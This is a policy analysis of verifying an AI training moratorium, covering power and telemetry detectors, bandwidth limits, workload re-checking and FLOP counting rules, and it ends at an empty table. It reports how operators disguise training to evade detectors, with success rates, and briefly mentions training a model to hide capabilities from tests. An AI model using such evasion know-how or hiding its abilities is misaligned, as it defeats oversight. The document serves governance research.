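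Amodei answered in a December post on X, which 凤凰网 translated in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He says he read public choice theory, the economic study of political incentives, to test the accusation while working on a Californian AI bill in 2024. He concluded that regulatory capture is real in some industries, but that critics' use of the idea against AI regulation makes almost no sense. He concedes that Anthropic is not free of bias, but argues that rules that look self-serving can turn out to be strict. For instance, an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lax, whereas one that must justify its decisions in court has to be rigorous.

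The details of the proposal partly support Amodei. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would not burden small newcomers. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, otherwise a severe critic, strongly agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The best evidence against Amodei is a leaked federal bill that Anthropic drafted. He admits that its provisions for overriding state law were too broad, and says that he had not read the text.

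The suspicion applies more strongly to a training moratorium than to a waiting period. A waiting period disadvantages the leading company, which must leave the best model idle. A ban that stops new training but permits old models would protect whichever company was ahead when it began, because no competitor could lawfully train a better model. Open-weight models would provide some competition, but only up to the level of capability they had already reached.

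### Which limits on use can be checked

A rule such as "anything except AI research" is useful only if somebody can tell when a company breaks it. Ansari rates twenty ways of governing inference, grouped into monitoring, verification and enforcement. For fifteen of the twenty, at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology in a commercial product. The ratings are one person's judgement, but a second rater assessed seven of them, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

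How reliable the existing tools are depends largely on who is trying to cheat. They work against users of low or medium skill when the company that runs the model cooperates. The company can identify its customers, keep records and refuse requests, but it has to do this for enormous numbers of small, often automated queries, and reading them intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring a training run does. Someone who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in safeguards, though controls on the provider's platform may still work. Those controls mostly don't apply to models that people run on their own machines.

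The waiting period raises a different problem, because the company itself is the one likely to cheat. It controls the logs, and an engineer's request for a model to speed up a training program can be worded much like any other programming request. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees would help. They could read internal records, talk to researchers and see which models the research teams had been using. They would still have to judge whether a piece of work was safety research, routine maintenance or an attempt to build a stronger model.

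This problem would be hardest to solve in a treaty between the US and China. Ansari finds none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Each government could check its own companies fairly well, but would have little assurance that the other was not secretly using its best existing models to design better ones.

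## Can inspectors tell inference from training?

A ban that permits inference leaves the chips running, so the verifier has to find out how they are being used. An operator that claims to be answering customers' questions could be training a banned model on the same machines. The two activities look alike from outside because both keep rows of identical servers busy around the clock, but they differ inside the chips in ways that are hard to hide completely. In 2026, several researchers measured how well a verifier could detect the difference.

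### What training does that inference does not

When a model answers a question, the chips perform a forward pass. They turn the text into numbers and pass these through the layers of the network to predict the next token. Inference consists of forward passes and little else. A training step begins the same way, but the chips then work back through the layers and calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the error. This backward pass produces one number, a gradient, for every parameter. Finally, the chips use the gradients to update the parameters.

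Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Processing a text without training on it requires only the forward pass, so training on the same text takes about three times as much computing and roughly three times the energy. An operator can reschedule this extra work but cannot train a model without it, as Rahman and Tajdari point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026).

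The update leaves a subtler trace, a brief dip in power draw, because the chip is mostly moving numbers in and out of memory and doing little arithmetic. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip distinguishes training better than any other feature of the power signal.

Large training runs also require chips to exchange a lot of data. The developer copies the model onto many groups of chips and gives each group different examples. After every step, the groups combine their gradients to keep the copies identical, and each group sends and receives about as much data as the model takes up. Groups that serve customers don't need to do this, because the answer to one customer's question doesn't depend on anyone else's. The exchange also makes power draw rise and fall repeatedly during a large run, as thousands of chips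 compute together and then wait for the gradients. Serving customers doesn't produce this pattern, because their requests arrive and finish at different times.

### Signals from a single chip

Nvidia's chips already have counters that track their power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Rahman, who works at MIRI, and Tajdari read nine such counters once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 for data centres. The runs included training, inference and work unrelated to AI, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier (a program that sorts recordings into categories) distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. The readings contain nothing about a model's parameters or data, so an operator would reveal few secrets by sharing them.

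The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the half-minute windows in which no training took place. At that rate, a verifier watching 100,000 chips that were not training would see about 3,000 of them flagged at any time. The verifier could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, or wait for the same chip to be flagged repeatedly, but would then miss more real training.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether a cheat could evade the classifier. Over five rounds, they disguised training in 20 ways and improved the classifier after each round. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained on all the others, to simulate a disguise that nobody had foreseen. Average accuracy was still 92 percent. Detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent for the hardest disguises, which were designed using a copy of the previous classifier. The classifier detected every disguise once it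 had been trained on examples of it.

Rahman and Tajdari regard the theft of the classifier as a disaster scenario, but under a treaty the monitored country might normally have access to it. The US and China would each have to let the other's monitoring software run in its data centres, and both would probably insist on inspecting the software first. More encouragingly, the classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that was spread over several chips, because the traffic between the chips provided further evidence. Frontier training always uses many chips, though the largest machine in this test had eight.

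The main weakness is that the operator controls the software that reads the counters, so a dishonest operator could report invented values. The method therefore needs chips that protect and sign their own readings, and such chips do not yet exist in a form that a rival government could trust.

A verifier can avoid this problem by measuring from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and of 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

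Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. Without having seen a given disguise before, the classifier still caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of them, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a rule that checks specifically for the dip left by the update raised that to at least 98 percent. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a run that normally takes 30 days would take between about 42 and 98. The verifier needs physical access, because somebody has to install a probe at each chip, protect it from tampering, and probably keep staff on site.

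### Checking work against a declaration

Both of these classifiers had to learn what training looks like. The program in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead learned only what the declared workload looks like and raised an alarm at anything else. Kimpson used one H200 and a small language model, and declared three activities: sitting idle, reading prompts and generating text. The last two are both inference, but they need separate recordings because their current looks different. Reading a prompt keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, whereas during text generation those units mostly wait for memory.

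Across 23.4 hours of recordings, the program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five disguises that were new to it. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, so the test provides little evidence about a busy chip. The data are compatible with as many as six false alarms an hour while the chip generates text.

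An alarm from this program means only that the chip did something undeclared. The alarm went off almost continuously when the chip ran harmless work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but does not by itself prove a violation. The program would suit a treaty that required operators to declare everything they run, since undeclared work would then be a breach whatever its purpose.

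The program's accuracy depends on the recording of permitted work that it learns from. When Kimpson left one of the declared activities out of the recording, the alarm sounded almost continuously whenever the chip performed that activity, which inspectors would notice. A recording that contained some training was worse, because the program could then miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors would have to watch the recording being made and test the monitor with known training afterwards. They would also have to record on several days, because when the program learned from only a few minutes of text generation, it flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days.

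Kimpson did not try the disguise that had lowered detection most in the two earlier studies. The declaration was also very short. A company that serves dozens of models and changes its software every week would have far more to declare, and nobody knows how quickly the work of recording it would grow.

### The rhythm of a whole data centre

Fitting a probe to each of 100,000 chips would be a large undertaking. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a single meter on the site's power supply might be enough. Published measurements suggest that each cycle of a large training run lasts about a second. The chips compute at high power for 55 to 80 percent of the cycle, then draw about 30 percent less while they exchange gradients. Because the chips do this in unison, the rise and fall should be visible in the whole site's power draw.

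The rhythm can drift. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheating part can change the pace for minutes or hours. A simple test that looked for one fixed frequency detected 98 percent of perfectly regular runs, but only 59 percent once the pace drifted a little. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strong each frequency is in each piece. It then looks for the path through the pieces that best fits a single, slowly changing frequency.

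This method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with false alarms in 1 percent of the five-minute windows that contained no large run. A meter that takes two readings a second is fast enough, provided it averages each reading over no more than half a second.

Of eight types of disguise, only one seriously weakened the method. In its most effective form, it hid training in 73 percent of the five-minute windows. Over a full day, the meter still detected 87 percent of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent. The operator would also need 93 percent more computing to train an equally good model. Another form of the same disguise needed 267 percent more, and the meter detected every run within six hours. The researchers measured the extra computing on a language model with only 30 million parameters, so the figures for frontier models may be quite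 different.

Monitoring for longer would not have caught many of the remaining 13 percent of runs. In nearly all of them, evidence did not build up over time because the disguise happened to suit the pace of the run. The extra time and expense of the disguise may not deter every operator either. A company that rents its chips would be unlikely to pay almost double, but a government that badly wanted a banned model might accept a run of two months instead of one.

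These results all come from simulated power readings. Data-centre operators don't share real ones, so Kimpson and colleagues generated theirs from a published model of training and their own model of inference, which they have not checked against measurements. They also assumed that power use at the meter follows the same pattern as power use at the chips.

Even a perfect meter of this kind would detect only the rhythm of a workload, and large batches of inference can have a rhythm similar to that of training. Small training runs that a treaty permits can also have this rhythm, and the meter could not reliably measure the size of a run. Reinforcement learning, which combines inference with training, would probably be even harder to classify.

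### How much work could a power meter miss?

Most proposals set their limits in FLOP, so a verifier may also want to know how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked whether a verifier could work this out from power readings. Every operation uses energy, so total energy should limit the amount of computing, but the same reading can fit very different amounts because the energy per operation varies. On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on how many digits the chip used for each number.

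The researchers express the uncertainty as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the operator's declared number format. If the verifier has a meter and can confirm that format, hidden work equal to at most 1.16 times that capacity might escape notice. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. A real operator might be unable to reach this upper bound. In a trial, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity.

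The bound falls to 0.34 if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed and repeats the declared work on its own hardware. It falls to 0.059 with further assumptions about the kind of hidden work and the chip's background power. Nobody has a reliable way to observe the clock speed yet, and all the measurements come from A100s, using the chips' own energy counters in place of an outside meter.

Even a hidden share of 0.059 would be a lot of compute in a large data centre. If the figure held for a site with 100,000 H100s, which nobody has shown, it would come to about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, enough to reach the MIRI agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days. Power metering may be a good way to detect a large synchronised run, but it is a poor way to prove that no smaller one took place.

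### Limiting the traffic between chips

Instead of trying to detect training, a verifier could make it impractical by restricting how much data groups of chips can exchange. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10¹² parameters on many groups of chips, connected by links of 25 gigabits per second. At two bytes per parameter, one set of updates takes up 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The time needed to send it is

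1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ (2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits per second) = 640 seconds

A training step normally takes a few seconds. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts it at 6.2 seconds for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. If every step had to wait 640 seconds for the updates, the run would take about a hundred times as long.

Serving text requires almost none of this capacity. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) assume up to 10,000 tokens per second from each chip. At two bytes per token, a group of 72 chips would send 1.4 megabytes per second, about 0.05 percent of what the link can carry, so the limit would not affect the group's service to customers.

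However, developers have learned to train with much less communication. Some methods let each group work alone for a hundred steps or more before it exchanges anything, and others compress the updates. Scher and Thiergart estimate that combining the two could reduce traffic by a factor of 10,000. The average delay per step in the example would then fall from 640 seconds to less than a tenth of a second, and a 25-gigabit link would no longer be an obstacle.

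Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a far lower limit, 1 megabit per second for a group of 128 chips, which they estimate is still enough for text. At that speed, a set of updates would take only about ten minutes to compute but almost two days to send, even compressed to a hundredth of its size. The gap between those times is wide, but it depends on training methods that keep improving, and they call their figures illustrative.

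Sarbakysh and Moskvin, supervised by one of the MIRI agreement's drafters, tested the idea on two servers with two A100s each. Training sent about 1 gigabyte per second between the servers, roughly 100,000 times the 10 kilobytes per second that text inference sent. They concluded that a limit of 1 megabyte per second would stop training from finishing in a reasonable time. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, which is below the limit. A training method that communicates less cut a run's total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but sending that much at the proposed limit would still take more than a day.

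The limit makes loading a new model slow. At 1 megabit per second, Llama 3.1 405B would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest a switch that opens a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours, but somebody would then have to make sure the operator used it only to load models. They also recommend metal shielding around each group, because a hidden radio link no faster than a 5G phone's connection could be enough for training.

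A limit on traffic between groups does not restrict training within one group. At 40 percent of top speed, 128 H100s could reach the MIRI agreement's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in a little over three weeks, and 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, without exchanging any data with the outside. Smaller groups would slow this down, but very large models need many chips just to run. Llama 3.1 405B does not fit on a server with eight H100s unless the operator compresses it. A bandwidth limit therefore works much better against training new frontier models than against improving existing ones.

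### Re-running declared work

Neither power readings nor bandwidth limits identify the model the chips are running. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that knowing the overall split between training and inference would not be enough, because it reveals so little about whether an operator is following the rules. A verifier can learn more by rerunning some of the operator's work and checking whether the results match. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into confirming that the declared work is genuine and confirming that the chips did nothing else.

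Verification of this sort starts with a record that the operator cannot change afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a device at the edge of the cluster that captures all traffic and reduces it to hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from data, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the data. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks for the original data. A cluster that both sides trust then runs the declared model on the same inputs and compares its outputs with the recorded ones.

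Random sampling makes this practical. If 1 percent of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one, whether the operator has a million records or a billion. An operator who falsified only one record in 100,000 would very probably escape 300 checks, so the verifier needs to decide how much cheating it can tolerate before it chooses a sample size.

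The outputs will not always match exactly, because chips can round numbers slightly differently. If a verifier accepts near matches, an operator could hide some results of secret work in ordinary answers. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a way to measure how much could be hidden. The operator has to show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen output well, and the better the prediction, the less hidden information the output can carry.

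To rule out undeclared work, the verifier can add up the chip-hours that the declared workloads needed and compare the total with what the site can supply. Any unexplained remainder has to be too small for a banned run. Power readings become more useful because repeating the declared work lets the verifier estimate how much energy it should have used.

These checks burden operators far more than a power meter does. To repeat a chatbot's reply, the trusted cluster needs the customer's prompt and the model's parameters, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. If the sample included one of the hospital's discharge letters, the prompt would contain a patient's medical notes. The operator would also have to keep such data until the verifier could no longer request it, even if customers expected the data to be deleted sooner.

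For this reason, the verifier would not handle the data itself. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes checks run on machines with no outside connection. Inspectors would guard these machines and wipe their memory. Several different machines would repeat the same check in case one had been tampered with. A version on MIRI's website adds zero-knowledge proofs as a possible fallback. These can show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, but they would replace the trusted machines only if the technique matures.

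Opinions differ on how soon rival governments could build such a facility. Scher and Thiergart call trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", but *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That would include installing special hardware in the data centres and building the shared facility.

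### From one chip to a data centre

The measurements with an outside probe come from one H200 at a time. Kimpson's test used a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a trillion-parameter model. Rahman and Tajdari's eight-chip servers are the largest real machines on which any of these researchers detected training, and the bandwidth test used four chips in all. The evidence that a meter could detect training from a site's power supply comes only from simulation.

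No published experiment has put an outside meter on a working data centre while thousands of chips trained a model. Nor has anyone run these detectors for months on real customer traffic, where false alarms would add up, against an operator who could study the detectors and adapt. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure training on several chips at once but do not yet have the equipment. The devices that would record network traffic are at an even earlier stage. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists large-scale manufacture among the unsolved problems and proposes starting with a demonstration at a site that runs only inference.

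Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade both chip-based and external methods until research has advanced considerably. They think staff interviews and whistleblower protections could start much sooner, although nobody knows how many people would talk. Scher and Thiergart add that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology. A moratorium that began soon would have to rely heavily on inspectors inside the data centres, and on operators willing to let them in.

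## How should work that mixes inference and training be counted?

Developers now often train models on text generated by a model, sometimes by the same model a few minutes earlier. Generating this text is inference, but the text is then used to change a model's parameters. Even an inspector who knew exactly what every chip was doing would have to decide how much of that work to count as training. Counting the inference can make an otherwise legal run illegal.

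The MIRI agreement defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". Scher and colleagues list pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play (in which a system learns by playing against itself) as examples. The definition does not specify where such a process begins and ends, or which of its operations count.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at each task, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that writing the attempts took 49 percent of the time in its own tests, and 58 percent when the model reasoned for longer. This share grows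 as the attempts get longer. *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70 percent for attempts of up to 16,000 tokens, and *History Rhymes* (2025) reports more than 95 percent for limits of 32,000 or above.

These figures mostly measure chip time, but a FLOP limit counts operations. Generation takes a long time relative to the FLOP it uses because the chips often wait for data from memory, and then for the longest attempt to finish. In a step that *History Rhymes* examined, the first chip to finish sat idle for about 76 percent of the generation phase.

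Generation can be a much smaller part of the run when measured in operations. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the usual two FLOP per parameter for generating each token and six for the update, and sometimes adds two more for comparing the model with a reference copy. By this count, generation is a fifth to a quarter of the total if the developer trains on every attempt. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, estimated the split for small models learning mathematics. In the runs that earned the most reward, updates took about 72 percent of the FLOP when simple rules graded the answers, but about 44 percent when a second model graded them, because that grading also requires inference.

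Generation accounts for most of the FLOP when the developer discards most of what the model writes. The developers of INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, discarded every problem on which all the attempts earned the same score, because the model learns almost nothing from such problems. They kept generating attempts until they had a full batch of useful problems. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that generation took about 4.5 times as many FLOP as training, or just over four fifths of the total.

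Suppose a company improves an old model with a run like this of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and ignore the cost of grading:

generation: 4/5 × 5 × 10²³ = 4 × 10²³ FLOP

updates: 1/5 × 5 × 10²³ = 1 × 10²³ FLOP

If the authority counts all the compute, the run uses five times the MIRI agreement's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP. If it counts only updates, the run is exactly at the limit and therefore lawful. Measurement errors are small by comparison. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, found that the two standard ways of estimating a run's FLOP differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

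The agreement's wording favours the larger figure, because it names reinforcement learning as a whole, and the model would have nothing to learn from without the attempts. But the company could answer that generating them is ordinary inference, especially if it happens elsewhere. INTELLECT-2's developers made the updates on a central cluster while volunteers' computers generated the attempts. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that this is practical because reinforcement learning can involve a thousand forward passes for every backward pass, so the machines can work over slow connections.

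The approval procedure also fits this kind of training badly. The technical body is supposed to see all the training data in advance, but in reinforcement learning the model generates most of it during training. Inspectors could at best approve the tasks, the grader and the starting model.

### Synthetic data and distillation

The attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning soon lose their value for training, because they reflect an earlier version of the model. Synthetic data, which one model writes to train another, stays useful for longer, and many developers can use the same set. Erben and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on synthetic data raised a small model's score on school mathematics from 45 to 68 percent, using about 2 percent as much computing as its original training.

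Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". The student can learn from the teacher's finished answers, which are synthetic data. It can also learn from soft labels, the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token.

The MIRI definition handles both synthetic data and distillation poorly. If a model generates a dataset in March and a developer trains on it in June, only the June work optimises parameters, so on a narrow reading the March work never counts, however large it was. In distillation, the teacher's FLOP probably do count if it produces soft labels while the student trains. If the developer saves the labels to disk first, the same operations look like dataset preparation, which the narrow reading excludes.

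The draft also sets a higher limit for distillation. A company may use 10²³ FLOP to improve an old model directly, but 10²⁴ to train a new student model from scratch on the old model's answers, because that counts as pre-training. The inspectors could still refuse the run, or the technical body could leave distillation off its list of approved methods, but the draft does not mention the problem.

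### Fine-tuning and models that keep learning

Light fine-tuning for a customer is clearly training, but it is usually far too small to need approval. Often the developer freezes the original parameters and trains only a small add-on. A company might claim that the add-on is a new model with its own allowance, and the definitions don't address that claim.

Some models keep learning while people use them. A model that only saves notes and reads them later is not being trained, because its parameters stay the same. If its parameters do change, it is hard to say when the training run ends. Suppose a trillion-parameter model trains every night on that day's work, using 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP each time. The training never needs approval if each night counts as a separate run, but if all the nights count as one run, it needs approval after 17 days and becomes illegal after five and a half months.

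### What each counting rule would catch and miss

Counting only updates has the advantage of not restricting ordinary inference, but it would still catch some work that few people worry about. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B into a usable assistant took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 1 percent of the pre-training compute but three and a half times the MIRI limit.

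A rule that counts only training updates would miss most of the computing in methods that rely on search. AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go better than any human by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move and 10¹¹ to train on it. The rule would leave out 99.8 percent of that total. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trains a small model to suggest ideas to a large model that is not itself trained. To score the small model's suggestions for a single problem, the large model generates 1,024 answers. Almost none of this computing would count, although the purpose of the training is to get better answers from the large model.

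Companies would also respond to the rule by generating more attempts and training on only the best. This has diminishing returns, since Wilhelm and Kao found that runs that generate too much underuse the model's capacity to learn. There would still be no legal limit on how much a company could generate.

The alternative is to count all compute that contributes to updating a model's weights. This includes all of reinforcement learning, but it requires a decision about how far back to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) go back far enough to include synthetic data generation, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports. A distilled model's total also includes the compute of the model it came from, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes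 guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

A high compute count brings extra duties in the EU but would make a model illegal under a moratorium, so the same counting rule would do far more damage. A hospital could not distil an old frontier model into a small one for its own computers, because the compute used to train the old model would count towards the small one and put it over the limit. The rule would also affect models trained on public datasets. A model with 500 billion parameters needs about 10²⁴ FLOP to write a trillion tokens, and any small model that a university trained on that text would be at the limit before its own training began.

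Erben and colleagues suggest a narrower test. A computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. Reinforcement learning, self-play and soft labels count under this test, but reusable datasets do not. The test would protect the hospital and the universities, but it would also let a company use its best old model to write as much training data as it likes.

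Distillation can escape even the wide rule if the rule doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher model. A teacher with a trillion parameters needs only 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to generate a billion tokens, which might be enough to pass on a specialised and dangerous skill. FLOP are a poor measure of what a student learns from a teacher whose compute-intensive training is already complete.

That is an argument for judging a model by its capability. Scher and colleagues would prefer this approach if anyone could predict capability before training. A fixed ceiling on capability would forbid harmless repairs to any old model already above it, so the authority would have to measure improvement instead, with tests before and after each run. Such tests can miss capabilities, and a developer could also train the model to hide what it can do. The MIRI agreement gives capability tests a supporting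 role by letting the technical body test models trained within the limits and use the results to revise those limits.

For a moratorium that relies on a FLOP limit, the narrower test from Erben and colleagues is probably the best starting point, because it closes the largest gap without making ordinary datasets illegal. Synthetic data and distillation need a separate rule, perhaps a duty to declare which model wrote the data and how much of it there is. Developers should also report generation, grading and updates separately, as Wilhelm and Kao recommend, because runs with the same total compute can work in very different ways.

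### Should small fine-tunings add up?

The agreement's limits apply to each run, so a company could train an old model in a hundred runs of just under 10²² FLOP without having to report any of them, even though the total would be almost ten times the post-training limit. Inspectors at a large data centre might notice, but it is unclear what they could object to. Article VIII restricts research into training methods designed to evade the limits, but splitting a run into pieces requires no research. An authority could call the whole series one "computational process", but it would then have to argue about what the company had planned.

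EU law has a similar gap. A company that modifies someone else's model may take on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For DeepSeek-V3, a third would be 10²⁴ FLOP. Several smaller modifications could together exceed that without triggering those duties if nobody added them up.

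Adding up training runs makes sense only when each run builds on the one before. If 2,500 hospitals each fine-tuned the same open-weight model with 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, together they would use 10²³ FLOP, the entire post-training limit, but each hospital's model would have had only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of new training. The authority should therefore count only the runs that turned the original model into the version in question. If a developer merged separately trained versions into one model, the total would have to include the runs behind every version. This total may overstate the merged model's abilities, which, as Erben and colleagues note, don't grow in proportion.

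For each version of a model, the operator would have to record the parent models, the FLOP used for generation, grading and updates, the origin of any synthetic data, and the chips and hours used. A hash of the parameters before and after each run would link the records. The chip activity registries that Scher and Thiergart propose would supply the hours, but they would also need to record which model each run continued. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes tamper-proof hardware, not yet built, that could combine reports from many chips to prove that a model used less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the details.

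A rule like this would burden hospitals that currently have nothing to report. Exempting runs below 10²⁰ FLOP would spare most of them, and a company that wanted to hide 10²³ FLOP would have to split it across more than a thousand runs. Models that keep learning would need different treatment, because a compute total that never resets would eventually make any such model illegal, while one that resets every year would allow steady improvement.

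The records would also cover only monitored data centres. The agreement leaves up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, which could train an open-weight model with a further 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks. If the owner later brought that model to a monitored site, its hash would match no record. Inspectors would know that part of its history was missing, but not how much training it had received.

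## Which narrow and scientific models could still be trained?

Most scientific models take far less computing to train than a frontier chatbot, so developers could keep training them under the MIRI agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A few of the largest biological models exceed the limit, and many robot controllers and mathematical provers start from a general-purpose model. Whether work on these could continue depends on what "narrow" means, which neither draft treaty defines.

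### How much computing scientific models use

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next word. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, report that the largest version has 40.3 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA letters. At six FLOP per parameter per letter, that comes to

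6 × (40.3 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) = 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Evo 2 would therefore need an exemption, although it cannot hold a conversation. Brixi and colleagues put ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, at 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 7 percent over the limit. Amazon's *EvolutionaryScale launches with ESM3* gives a round 10²⁴, exactly at the limit. The two standard ways of estimating a run's FLOP differ by more than 7 percent, so whether a run like ESM3's was legal would depend on the method used.

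Evo 2 used about 150 times as much computing as AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, according to Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*. That implies roughly 1.5 × 10²² FLOP for AlphaFold, and a run of that size would need approval but no exemption. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's ten-day weather forecaster, trained for about four weeks on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips, which could have performed at most about 2 × 10²² FLOP in that time. At 40 percent of the chips' top speed, the run would fall just below the approval threshold.

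Makers of self-driving cars rarely publish the size of their training runs, but some have enough chips to pass the limit quickly. Tesla reported in early 2025 that it had completed a cluster of about 50,000 H100s for training its driving software. At 40 percent of top speed, a cluster that size would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours.

More scientific models will reach the limit if current trends continue. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of the largest protein language models, such as the ESM series, has been growing about 3.7-fold a year. At that rate, a developer who now uses a tenth of the limit would reach it in less than two years. Compute for specialised biological models such as AlphaFold has grown more slowly, about 2.2-fold a year, though both rates are very uncertain.

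### Four ways to define "narrow"

A drafter could define a narrow model by its training compute, its data, its tested abilities or its intended use. Compute is the easiest to measure, but a rule based only on compute would forbid Evo 2 and allow OLMo 2 13B, a small general language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Training OLMo 2 13B took 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the limit.

An exemption defined by training data might let anyone train on DNA, proteins or weather records, but not on general text. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used a similar definition to make the rules for biology stricter. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that developers had to report models trained primarily on biological sequences if training used more than 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the general threshold. A moratorium could use the same definition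 to exempt Evo 2 and ESM3, and inspectors could check the data before training began.

The word "primarily" would cause problems, however. If it meant 90 percent, a model trained on as much data as Evo 2 could use 930 billion tokens of ordinary text, more than three times the 300 billion tokens used to train Pythia 12B, an older general language model. A rule that allowed no general text would exclude a medical model that has to read doctors' notes.

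Testing a model's abilities comes closest to what supporters of a moratorium care about. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues for building AI tools instead of general superhuman systems. He describes general-purpose systems as able to do many tasks their developers never trained them for, and to learn new ones in use.

Evo 2 has a broad range of abilities within biology. It can estimate whether a mutation is harmful and write a plausible mitochondrial genome, though nobody trained it specifically for either task. Brixi and colleagues say they emphasised "generalist capabilities over task-specific optimization". Drafters of a moratorium would have to specify whether breadth within biology makes a model general, or whether it must also write software and legal letters.

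A definition based on intended use would allow the most. The European Commission takes this approach in part. Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission's examples of models likely to escape the rules for general-purpose AI include those with a defined task, such as weather modelling, but it calls the classification vague. Under a moratorium, a company could exploit such a definition by building a general chatbot, selling it only to radiologists and calling it a medical device.

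The table shows which systems would count as narrow under each definition.

| Model | Training FLOP | By compute (under 10²⁴) | By data | By tested abilities | By intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
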